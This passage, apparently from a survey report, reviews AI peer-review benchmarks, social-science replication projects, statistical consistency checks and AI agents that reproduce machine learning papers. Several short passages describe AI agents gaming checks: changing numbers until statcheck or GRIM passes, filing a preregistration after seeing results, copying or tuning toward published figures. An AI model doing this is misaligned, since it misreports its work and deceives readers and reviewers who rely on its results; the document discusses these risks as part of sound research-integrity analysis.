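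Instructions mattered nearly as much as the model. Claude Code, a coding agent, caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when the prompt only asked for a referee report, and 61.0% when it listed what to check. The agent just read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but it wrote and ran 21 scripts to test the papers' numbers and equations when given the long one. It never opened a cited paper, although it had access to them. Skepthical has to open them, which probably explains its lead on citation errors in astrophysics. That lead disappeared on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had already covered the literature. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the best result on those papers, 81.1%.

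These rates are well above the 30% that the *BMJ*'s reviewers managed, but the errors, the fields and the decade were all different.

Missing information is harder to spot than a wrong statement. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught nearly everything in the first set, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text as well as altering it. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (fixing the hypothesis and analysis in a dated record before seeing results) and about whether the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about these, since their absence lets authors try many analyses and publish the one that worked.

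*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of the planted errors. OpenAIReview, a system from the researchers' own university, reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. This configuration caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. GPT-5.5 did much better on mathematics in Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark, so catch rates for a type of error don't carry over well from one set of planted errors to another. Some of the planted errors that were missed may not have been real errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors and five to be unclear.

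In all three benchmarks, language models decided whether a reviewer's comment matched a planted error, and people checked only small samples of the matches. Matching comments to errors is a narrower task than giving the integrity verdicts on which LLM judges disagreed in the audits. Zubeldia and colleagues' three judges were unanimous 93.5% of the time.

### Pooling reviewers, and what it costs

Different models miss somewhat different errors. Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one alone caught 71. Nguyen and colleagues reached 83.3% by pooling six models. Running the same model several times didn't help in Litvak's tests.

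Combining reviewers helps less than their number would suggest. If the eleven systems that Litvak ranked had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. They all missed the same seven, which shows that the systems tend to fail on the same errors.

Pooling also combines false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper, in the run that caught 71 errors. Litvak didn't assess whether the other comments were right, and systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure false alarms in their benchmark either, but they did collect votes from users of a public version of OpenAIReview, who liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model sorted the disliked comments by likely reason and classed 109 as false positives and 49 as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of all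 comments, so the votes are better evidence of what annoys authors than of how often the system is wrong.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their reviewers on clean copies, which had no planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. A false alarm rate would instead be the share of sound claims that were flagged. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and about three were clearly false, or one for every five papers. Across the stronger systems, flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's mathematics module judged those flags, which may have favoured Skepthical.

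All these figures come from isolated mistakes in otherwise genuine papers. AI reviewers have accepted papers that researchers deliberately made unsound, so a good catch rate on planted errors gives little protection against an author trying to deceive the reviewer.

### Running a checker on published papers

Nobody knows in advance which errors a published paper contains. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from the leading AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the leading AI journal TMLR. The checker first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty calculations or text that contradicted a table, then tried to remove false positives in a second pass. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

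Members of the team examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%) as correct. They drew the 60 only from papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake. Most papers had no such flag, so the 83% may not hold for the full set.

This kind of check can't show what the checker missed, so Bianchi and colleagues also planted errors. They made 15 altered copies of five of their own papers, with six errors in each copy, and the checker caught 60% of the 90 errors. If it catches the same share of naturally occurring errors, and if 83% of its flags are right throughout, then 4.7 flags per paper correspond to about 6.5 real errors. Both assumptions are shaky. Authors and reviewers had already read the published papers, so the errors left in them may be harder to find than planted ones.

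The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer files could explain some of the increase, because NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main document during this period. But the average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The human checkers judged that 86 of the 263 might change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. The AI checker put 76 in that category, and the two lists had 62 in common.

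## Mass repetitions of published human research

Planted errors measure how well reviewers spot deliberate mistakes. To learn how often published findings fail for other reasons, researchers have to repeat the work. Social scientists began doing this on a large scale in the 2010s, and the results became known as the reproducibility crisis. In the best-known project, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies with new participants and found the original effect in 36% of them. Despite its title, the project tested replication. It could not show whether the original calculations were correct, or whether another analyst would have drawn the same conclusion from the original data.

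SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) applied all three kinds of repetition to papers from one pool. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They drew on 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from economics to psychology. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for the project, mainly to find out whether people or programs could forecast which findings would replicate. The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

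### Repeating the same analysis

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to get the data for 600 papers. They searched journal pages, repositories and personal websites, then wrote to the authors. They obtained the authors' data for only 24% of the papers. For some of the others, they could rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census records.

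Analysts then tested 143 papers. They counted a claim as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the published one. They counted it as approximately reproduced if the values came within 15% of the originals and any p-value within 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a result below 0.05 is "statistically significant".)

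| What the analysts had | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Data rebuilt from public sources | 38% | 11% |
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |

Papers with data but no code fell in between. An analyst who starts from raw census files has to guess at every step the authors left out, and some will guess differently, so the low rate for rebuilt data doesn't mean that most of those papers were wrong. Authors who share their files may also be more careful, in which case the gap between the first two rows overstates the effect of sharing.

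The overall rate also depends on whether it includes the papers that nobody could test. About three quarters of the tested papers reproduced at least approximately, which is 17.5% of all 600. The lower figure is the better estimate of how much of this literature an outsider could verify with the same effort. Miske and colleagues found that the share of the 62 journals requiring data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025, while the share checking reproducibility before publication rose from 3% to 19%.

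A successful reproduction shows only that the authors reported their output accurately. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) reran papers in economics and political science, most of which used observational rather than experimental data. In a 2024 working paper from that project, they reported that over 85% of 110 papers reproduced in full and that about a quarter contained coding errors. At least one paper in ten must therefore have reproduced despite a coding error. The team found such errors by reading the code, which a program that only compares outputs would not do.

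### Letting other analysts choose the method

For the robustness test, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave the original data for each claim to at least five analysts. Each analyst read the original paper, chose what seemed the best way to test the claim, and reported one result. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

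The team compared effects using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. Only 34% of the new estimates came within 0.05 of the original, and 57% came within 0.20. Conclusions matched more often, with analysts reaching the original one in 74% of reanalyses. In 24% they found no effect or an unclear one, and in 2% they found an effect in the opposite direction.

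For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original authors. If each analyst had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, all five would have agreed only about 22% of the time. The disagreement is therefore concentrated in some of the studies. Analysts agreed with the original authors more often on experiments than on observational studies, probably because a controlled experiment leaves fewer choices about which variables to include. Analysts who rated their own statistical skill highly were no more likely to match the original result.

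The average effect was 0.73 in the original papers and 0.49 in the reanalyses. One would expect this difference if authors tended to choose the analysis that looked best, though the new analysts may instead have leaned towards smaller effects. True robustness may be lower than these figures suggest, because SCORE had already removed papers that failed reproduction and the analysts could see how the original authors had done the work. But some of the disagreement may come from weak reanalyses.

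### Collecting new data

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers on data the original authors had not used. Independent reviewers, often including an original author, commented on each replication plan before the team registered it and began work. The samples were large enough to give a typical replication a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

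Replications found a significant result in the same direction, the usual criterion for success, for 49% of papers. They found no significant effect for 40%, and a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern for 10%. The median correlation between the variables of interest fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the team replicated only positive findings. Studies that overestimate an effect by chance are more likely to reach significance, and a second measurement will on average be closer to the truth.

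Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria for success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. To see how results can differ so much between criteria, suppose that an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 545 people found 0.10 (all four numbers are medians from the project). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, is 0.12 to 0.37 for the original and 0.02 to 0.18 for the replication.

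| Criterion | Papers that passed | This example |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | 74.8% | Pass: the combined correlation is about 0.14 |
| The effect is not clearly below what the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting | 69.3% | Pass: that threshold is about 0.11 |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | 49.3% | Pass: *p* is about 0.02 |
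| The replication's effect lies inside the original's interval | 38.6% | Fail: 0.10 is below 0.12 |
| The original effect lies inside the replication's interval | 28.6% | Fail: 0.25 is above 0.18 |

The criterion with the highest pass rate is lenient because it counts the original evidence again. The two with the lowest pass rates are strict because they require the size of the effect to match, so even a replication that found a much larger effect would fail them.

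Daniël Lakens, a psychologist who studies research methods, objects to treating the criteria as 13 measures of one thing. In *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026), he argues that a replication should test whether the original claim can be made again by the same statistical rule and, if the original authors also made a claim about the size of the effect, whether the sizes differ meaningfully. This seems right for most practical purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a treatment does anything can accept the example above as a success, but someone deciding whether the treatment is worth its cost also needs to know that the effect shrank by more than half.

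### Passing one test says little about another

A paper's result on one of the three tests does little to predict its result on another, which suggests that the tests don't all measure a general quality of "good research". *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between pairs of tests. Even at 0.30, one test accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. Education had the highest estimated replication rate of any field (63%) but the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest estimated replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%).

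These correlations probably understate the true relationships. Each outcome is noisy, since a replication can fail by chance, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The correlation between robustness and reproduction is especially doubtful because papers that failed reproduction were not tested for robustness. Still, the tests detect different faults, so there is little reason to expect a close relationship.

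| Fault | Same data, same analysis | Same data, other analyses | New data, same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number copied wrongly into the paper | Caught | Often caught | Caught only if the number matters to the claim |
| Bug in the analysis code | Caught if someone rewrites the code | Often caught | Sometimes caught |
| Analysis chosen because it gave the best result | Missed | Often caught | Often caught |
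| Chance pattern in the sample | Missed | Usually missed | Usually caught |
| Measure that captures the wrong thing | Missed | Sometimes caught | Missed |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone relying on replication. Tyner and colleagues point out that the original study and its replication may share a bad measure or a confound (an outside factor that produces the apparent effect). Both studies will then reach the same wrong conclusion.

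### Checks that need only the paper

Repeating a study takes weeks or months, but psychologists have also developed tests that a computer can run on the published text in seconds. These tests check for numbers that cannot all be true.

The program statcheck recalculates the p-value of a reported test result and compares it with the printed one. If a paper reports *t*(28) = 1.90 and *p* = 0.03, statcheck flags it, because a *t* value of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on nearly thirty years of articles from eight journals for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016). About half of the papers with such tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that might have changed a conclusion. Statcheck can read only results in a standard format, and it doesn't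 show whether the error is in the p-value or in the numbers before it.

GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, tests whether an average is arithmetically possible. Suppose 25 people each rate their mood with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper gives an average of 3.46. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48, so no set of 25 ratings can average 3.46. Either the average or the number of people is wrong, or the paper has left something out, such as a missing answer.

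An average over *n* people, reported to two decimal places, can have only *n* of the 100 possible decimal endings. GRIM therefore catches a randomly mistaken average with probability 1 − *n*/100, which is 75% for 25 people, 20% for 80 and zero for 100 or more. Brown and Heathers, who introduced the method in *The GRIM Test* (2017), could apply it to 71 of 260 recent psychology articles. About half of those contained at least one impossible average.

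The same arithmetic works on AI benchmarks. On a test of 120 questions, a model can score 70.8% (85 correct) or 71.7% (86 correct), but not 71.3%. Scores are usually reported to one decimal place, so the check can catch some errors on tests of up to 1,000 questions, if the score comes from a single run and each answer is marked right or wrong. It would catch few of the misattributed numbers that auditors found in AI-written papers, because a score copied from another run on the same 120 questions is also a possible score.

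### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration makes it harder to report only the analysis that worked. With a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone has seen the results, so the authors have less to gain from a positive finding.

The clearest evidence in favour of registered reports comes from comparing their results with those of ordinary papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that, in a set of psychology papers, the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of registered reports. A success rate of 96% is hard to explain without selective reporting or publication. However, researchers may choose the registered format for ideas they doubt, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

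Registering a plan also leaves other problems in place. Of 62 registered reports in psychology, 36 came with both data and code, and analysts could reproduce the main results of only 21. Aczel and colleagues expect that universal preregistration would remove much of the tendency for original effects to be larger than those in reanalyses, but would hardly reduce disagreement among analysts. A registered analysis is still only one of several defensible ones, and not necessarily the best. Aczel and colleagues haven't tested this prediction.

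A reader also has to compare a paper with its preregistered plan. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023), Protzko and colleagues reported a very high replication rate and attributed it to practices including preregistration. The journal retracted the paper the next year, partly because they had not preregistered the analyses behind its main claim, although they wrote that they had.

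### Machine learning papers

Machine learning experiments run on computers, so in principle anyone with the files can repeat them. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) tested how often this works in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed data or hardware the team couldn't get. The team spent up to 40 working hours on each of the other 22 and did not ask the original authors for help.

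| What the team had | Papers | All completed experiments agreed | Some agreed | None agreed, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Counting partial successes, the team reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data, and 33% of those with data alone. The pattern resembles SCORE's, but the sample is tiny. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The standard for success was also loose, since one matching experiment was enough for a partial success, and the team finished every experiment in only three papers. In an earlier study that Gundersen and colleagues discuss, Edward Raff tried to reimplement algorithms from 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. Raff worked over several years on a narrower range of methods, so experience may account for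 some of the difference.

Gundersen and colleagues then examined which problems were associated with failure. They failed to reproduce any of the five papers whose described dataset differed from the version online, or any of the four that didn't describe the split between training and test data. Untidy or incomplete code didn't seem to prevent reproduction. They conclude that documenting the data matters more than documenting the code. The evidence that code documentation matters less is weak, because most faults in code can be noticed only when the code has been released, and the team reproduced nearly all the papers with released code anyway. The statistical model behind the ranking also used 20 types of problem to explain the results for only 22 papers, and the team had no separate papers to test it on.

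Gundersen and colleagues reviewed the checklists of leading AI conferences and found that all the conferences asked for code and data, but none required either. They also cite a 2023 count in which only 46% of papers claimed to release their code.

Even with a complete release, results can reproduce perfectly and still be wrong if information from the test set has leaked into training. Suppose a researcher has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 measurements of each patient. The researcher picks the ten measurements that best separate the ill from the healthy, and only then sets some patients aside for testing. A model trained on those ten measurements will appear to do well on the test patients even if every measurement is random noise, because the researcher used those patients' diagnoses to choose the measurements.

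*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction in detail, where several papers had reported that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not meaningfully better. The 294 papers are cases that someone looked for and found, so they don't show how common leakage is. To detect leakage, a checker has to trace how the data reached the model or test the model on data collected afterwards.

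### What carries over to AI-written research

Missing data was the largest obstacle to reproduction in SCORE, and this lesson applies most directly to research produced by AI systems. An AI research agent can easily save its data, code and logs as it works. But whoever runs the agent still has to release them, and many developers of research agents have not released the seeds or logs from their own runs. If an experiment relies on a company's closed model, outsiders may also be unable to repeat it once the company changes or withdraws that model.

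SCORE's percentages can't be assumed to hold for AI-written work. The 49% describes positive findings about people, published in established journals during one decade. Some of those replications may have failed because the participants or circumstances were different. An experiment on a fixed model and dataset avoids much of that problem, but an agent can run hundreds of variants in a day and keep the best, which few psychologists could do. Nobody can say in advance whether the failure rate for AI-written work will be higher or lower.

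Preregistration is easier to cheat when experiments are this fast. A psychologist who wants to cheat has to recruit participants before filing the plan, which leaves traces with the university and the participants. An agent could run the whole study in an hour, see the results, and then file a plan that predicts them, with a genuine date. To trust the plan, a reader would also need a complete record of what the agent ran before that date.

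Statcheck and GRIM have a related weakness. They worked well on psychology papers because the authors didn't know anyone would run them. An AI agent that can run both tests on its own draft will remove the impossible numbers, sometimes by correcting the mistake and sometimes by changing the number until it passes.

The multi-analyst test depends on analysts who think differently. Aczel and colleagues used hundreds of analysts with different training, and their disagreement showed how much the results depended on each analytic choice. Asking one language model to analyse the data five times would be far cheaper, but all five runs may use the same analysis for the same reasons. AI reviewers from several companies all missed the same seven planted errors in Litvak's test, so even using different models would not guarantee independent judgements. Five matching answers from AI analysts are therefore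 weaker evidence of robustness than five from SCORE's volunteers.

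## AI agents that repeat published experiments

SCORE needed 865 researchers. Many Labs, an earlier project in psychology, replicated fewer than 30 studies over several years, while scientists publish about three million papers a year, according to IFP, an American think tank. AI research agents have made the part of this work that runs on a computer much cheaper. An agent can rerun an analysis or retrain a model but can't recruit new participants, so agents mostly do reproductions rather than replications.

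In 2025, AI agents were still poor at repeating published experiments. PaperBench, a benchmark from that year, tested whether they could rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, without the authors' code. Graders divided the work into 8,316 small items, using criteria developed with the papers' authors. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21% of the available credit. Scores since then have depended heavily on how much the agent has to rebuild.

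### Running the authors' code

Agents now do well when the authors supply working code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have nearly reached the top score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun released code and recover known results. K-Dense, a company that sells AI tools for science, reports that agents completed about 93% of the tasks and reproduced about 78% of the papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench, a similar test for the social sciences.

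Both benchmarks include only papers whose materials already worked, so their scores measure the agents' performance and are not evidence that 78% of published social science would reproduce.

A successful rerun also does not show whether the paper explains its result. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* argues that if nobody can get a paper's result without the authors' code, the paper may have failed to describe what made the method work.

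### Rebuilding an analysis from the data

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the original data from social science papers and a description of the method, but not the code, so the agents had to write the analysis themselves. For the three best agents, the new coefficients (estimated effect sizes) had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time.

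Neither criterion is strict. Random guessing would get the sign right half the time, and a wide interval includes estimates far from the original. SCORE's analysts had to come within 15% of the published values, so their results are not comparable to these.

The software around the model made a large difference to its results. GPT-5.4 did best in the program OpenCode and worse in two others, one of them OpenAI's own. Kohler and colleagues found that the model read and wrote far more text in OpenCode, which made the runs longer and more expensive. An agent that fails in one program might therefore succeed in another that costs more to run.

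### Rebuilding machine learning experiments

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave an agent four papers that apply machine learning to physical systems. The agent could use the text and any data but not the authors' code. It first listed the computational claims in the paper as targets. To mark a target as matched, it had to store five things:

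- the new result
- a record of the run that produced it
- a link from the result to the code, settings, random seed and relevant passages of the paper
- a comparison with the published result
- the place where the result appears in the final report

A separate program blocked the project from closing until every target had one of these. It also compared digital fingerprints of the files to catch figures the agent had copied from the paper.

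In twelve runs, the agent matched all 158 targets. The agent chose both the targets and the rule for accepting a match, which weakens this evidence. Repeated runs on the same paper differed in their targets, rules and degree of numerical agreement. Three of the four papers introduced popular methods in 2016 and 2017, so the model's training data probably included code for them. Bilionis co-wrote the fourth.

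Salunkhe and colleagues gave agents less freedom in RECLAIM, a benchmark of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, the team fixed in advance one result to reproduce, how close the agent had to come, and how many hours it could use a graphics processor (GPU). They chose the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the paper's main claim. For one target, the agent had to run its own experiment and reach 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images.

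| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 (15%) |

Papers without code are rarer at NeurIPS than in this sample. Weighting the three groups by how common they are there gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash a rate of about 30%. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test any agents from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models are stronger, so the current limit is probably higher.

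Many failures were due more to the agents than to the papers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU budget on average. On the papers with the largest budget, 96 hours on an Nvidia H100, 48 attempts used 6.2% of the available time and only one succeeded. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents often made partial progress, though. When only the trained model was missing, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached at least a verified partial result on 22 of 33 papers.

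An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the runs. It traced each reported number to the run that produced it and gave a score of zero if the agent had copied the number from the paper. It confirmed 73 reproductions across all four agents. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the judge's scores. Their "reproduced" verdicts matched the judge's with an F1 of 0.82, so the success rates are approximate. If the people also confirmed 73 runs, about 60 of them would be runs the judge confirmed.

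### Finding obstacles by reading

Some agents look for problems without repeating the experiment. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against complaints that programmers had posted about the released code of machine learning papers. The best agent raised an issue related to one of these complaints for about 90% of papers without running the code, but it was worse at locating the fault. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate.

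In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare papers with their code and write small tests for about half of its findings. The agent examined 100 randomly chosen papers, 87 of which had code available, and reported 609 discrepancies. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. This error rate is low, but it doesn't account for anything the agent missed. Only eight of the 100 papers had code that the agent could find for every result it tried to trace.

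### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions event

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. The guide for agents, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, and the contest rules describe the process:

1. The entrant chose a paper, and a script created a logbook (a public record of the work) with one page for each major claim.
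2. The agent ran its experiments through software that saved each command, its output and how long it took. Where feasible, it had to run at least one substantial experiment on rented hardware and state its scale relative to the original.
3. The agent published the logbook with its code, data and results, after a script had checked the layout.
4. An LLM judge read the logbook and gave each claim a verdict. A full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale earned one, and anything else earned nothing.

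The organisers told the judge not to trust a logbook's assessment of itself, and they rechecked every claimed falsification, according to Salunkhe and colleagues.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. That was about a third of the papers at ICML, which accepted 6,352 according to *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026). The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event for papers on reproducibility, accepted 16 papers this year, though each is a full study.

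| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Teams reached conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

These groups overlap because one paper can have both a verified and a falsified claim. Abid also gives a total of 35,908 claims, or 16 per paper but only about five per logbook. The leading entrants' papers had about five claims each, so the total probably includes each claim once for every team that tested it.

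The agents found real errors. One paper's theorem about robustness was wrong. Another paper's code used a different loss function (the quantity a model learns to minimise) from the one in its theory. In a third, padding (filler that makes texts the same length) had distorted the evaluation. Some experiments had stopped too early to reveal a counterexample. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. However, some of the agents' claimed falsifications were wrong.

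### Why two teams could both be right

A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the second-place entrant, recounted the published verdicts and found that the judge had marked 405 claims across 240 papers as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. ProCreations had 267 "falsified" verdicts, and in 142 of these cases another team had a "verified" verdict for the same claim.

One of these claims was a mathematical statement about a range of values, including the endpoint 2/3. ProCreations found that the statement failed at the endpoint. The other team found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5 and failed at 0.66, but attributed the failure to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion. The judge was thus assessing the quality of each logbook, and readers had to compare the two experiments to find out whether the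 claim was true.

An inconclusive result earned nothing, so the scoring discouraged uncertainty, though it didn't favour agreement over disagreement. The leading entrant published 363 logbooks and had 91% of its 1,941 claims verified, with only eight inconclusive. RECLAIM's best agent succeeded on 41% of papers, even with everything supplied. Entrants could choose easy papers and use stronger models, which may explain much of the difference, but a more lenient judge would have the same effect.

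The rules made some results hard to interpret. Entrants could replace a paper's closed model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction, if they documented the change. A success suggests that the finding holds for more than one model, but a failure may be due to the replacement. Only entrants seeking one of two special prizes had to publish their agent's full session, so readers often couldn't tell how many attempts came before the reported one.

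Toy experiments could be almost unrelated to the claim they were meant to test. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the entrant JIghomena took on a paper about training that leads a model to cheat on coding tests and deceive. JIghomena's experiment gave a different model five maths problems, and it solved two. JIghomena estimated that this should earn two toy-scale points. In another logbook, JIghomena defended a general test of repeated attempts at maths problems as a proxy for the claims of most ICML papers on language models. Such a test shows that a model can solve maths problems, which was not in dispute.

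### An audit of the conference's top papers

In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an audit of the 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation, which were 0.7% of all submissions. SAI's software read each paper, ran any available code and compared the results with the paper's claims.

Only eight papers had more than 80% of their claims reproduced, and 34 had more than 40%. Press accounts give different totals. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports 105 completed reproductions but also says that only 104 papers had open code. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports 92 papers with at least five testable claims. The eight papers are 8% of the first total and 9% of the second.

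The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, but this figure includes experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had. Excluding them raises the median to between 42% and 50%. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from untested claims, and it would be misleading to report that over 90% of top papers failed. Four papers depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn.

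The audit's specific findings are more convincing than its totals. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. Another contained a table of ratings by a judge model, but the released code included neither that model nor a script to produce the table. Anyone with the files can check either finding without trusting SAI's agent.

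### What a repetition costs

SAI estimated that the median cost of a full rerun of one of these papers would be about $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices, according to 机器之心. The estimate exceeded $100,000 for 17 papers and was nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive one. Using agents reduces the labour cost of a rerun but not the computing cost.

RECLAIM kept costs down by testing one small experiment per paper. At its rate of $2 an hour for an H100, even the largest budget of 96 hours costs $192, plus the cost of the language model. According to Hugging Face, the ICML event offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, enough for about ten hours at that rate. Entrants could also spend their own money, but the small credit explains why many would choose a toy version.

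Routine checking is already practical for proofs, small experiments and consistency between a paper and its code. Claims about training large models still take a lot of compute to test, and an experiment on a small model can't show whether an effect appears only at a larger scale.

### What a failed attempt shows

An agent may fail to reproduce a true result because a file is missing, the description is vague, the experiment is too small, or the agent makes a mistake or gives up. One entrant concluded on Hugging Face that a paper's claimed 18% improvement in image matching "does not reproduce at reduced scale", but the claim could still be true at full scale.

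An agent's failure to reproduce a claim is stronger evidence against the claim when the agent reproduces true claims more often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and each agent wrongly "reproduces" 5% of the false ones. The table compares an agent that reproduces 40% of the true claims with one that reproduces 90%.

| | Weaker agent (40%) | Stronger agent (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that fail | 480 | 80 |
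| False claims that fail | 190 | 190 |
| Share of failures that are false claims | 28% | 70% |
| Share of successes that are false claims | 3% | 1% |

With the weaker agent, a failure raises the probability that a claim is false from 20% to only 28%. A second failure by the same agent would add little if it got stuck at the same place. The published benchmarks don't provide enough information to fill in this table for real agents, because nobody knows which of their unreproduced results are true. RECLAIM confirmed that the files were accessible, but even a skilled person might not be able to get the published number from them.

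A failure to reproduce a result is much more informative if the agent ran the original experiment at full scale, showed that its code reproduced an intermediate result from the paper, and still got a different answer. A person can check a counterexample to a theorem directly, without these steps.

The assumed 5% may also be too low. An agent that has read the paper knows the number it is supposed to find, and can keep changing unstated settings until it gets close. RECLAIM's judge looked for copied and hard-coded values, but a number that the agent reached by trying many settings comes from a genuine run. If an AI agent wrote the paper, a second copy of the same model may fill gaps in the description with the same wrong assumptions. Hiding the published results from the agent until it has settled on a method would prevent it from adjusting settings to match them, but would not prevent the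 shared assumptions.

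## Prediction markets and other forecasts of replication

Fully rerunning a machine learning paper can cost thousands of dollars, even when an AI agent does the work. If people or programs could forecast which results will replicate, a laboratory could spend its money on repeating the doubtful ones. Most of the evidence on these forecasts comes from the social sciences, where organisers have asked researchers, and later programs, to predict the outcomes of planned replications.

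### From contract to price

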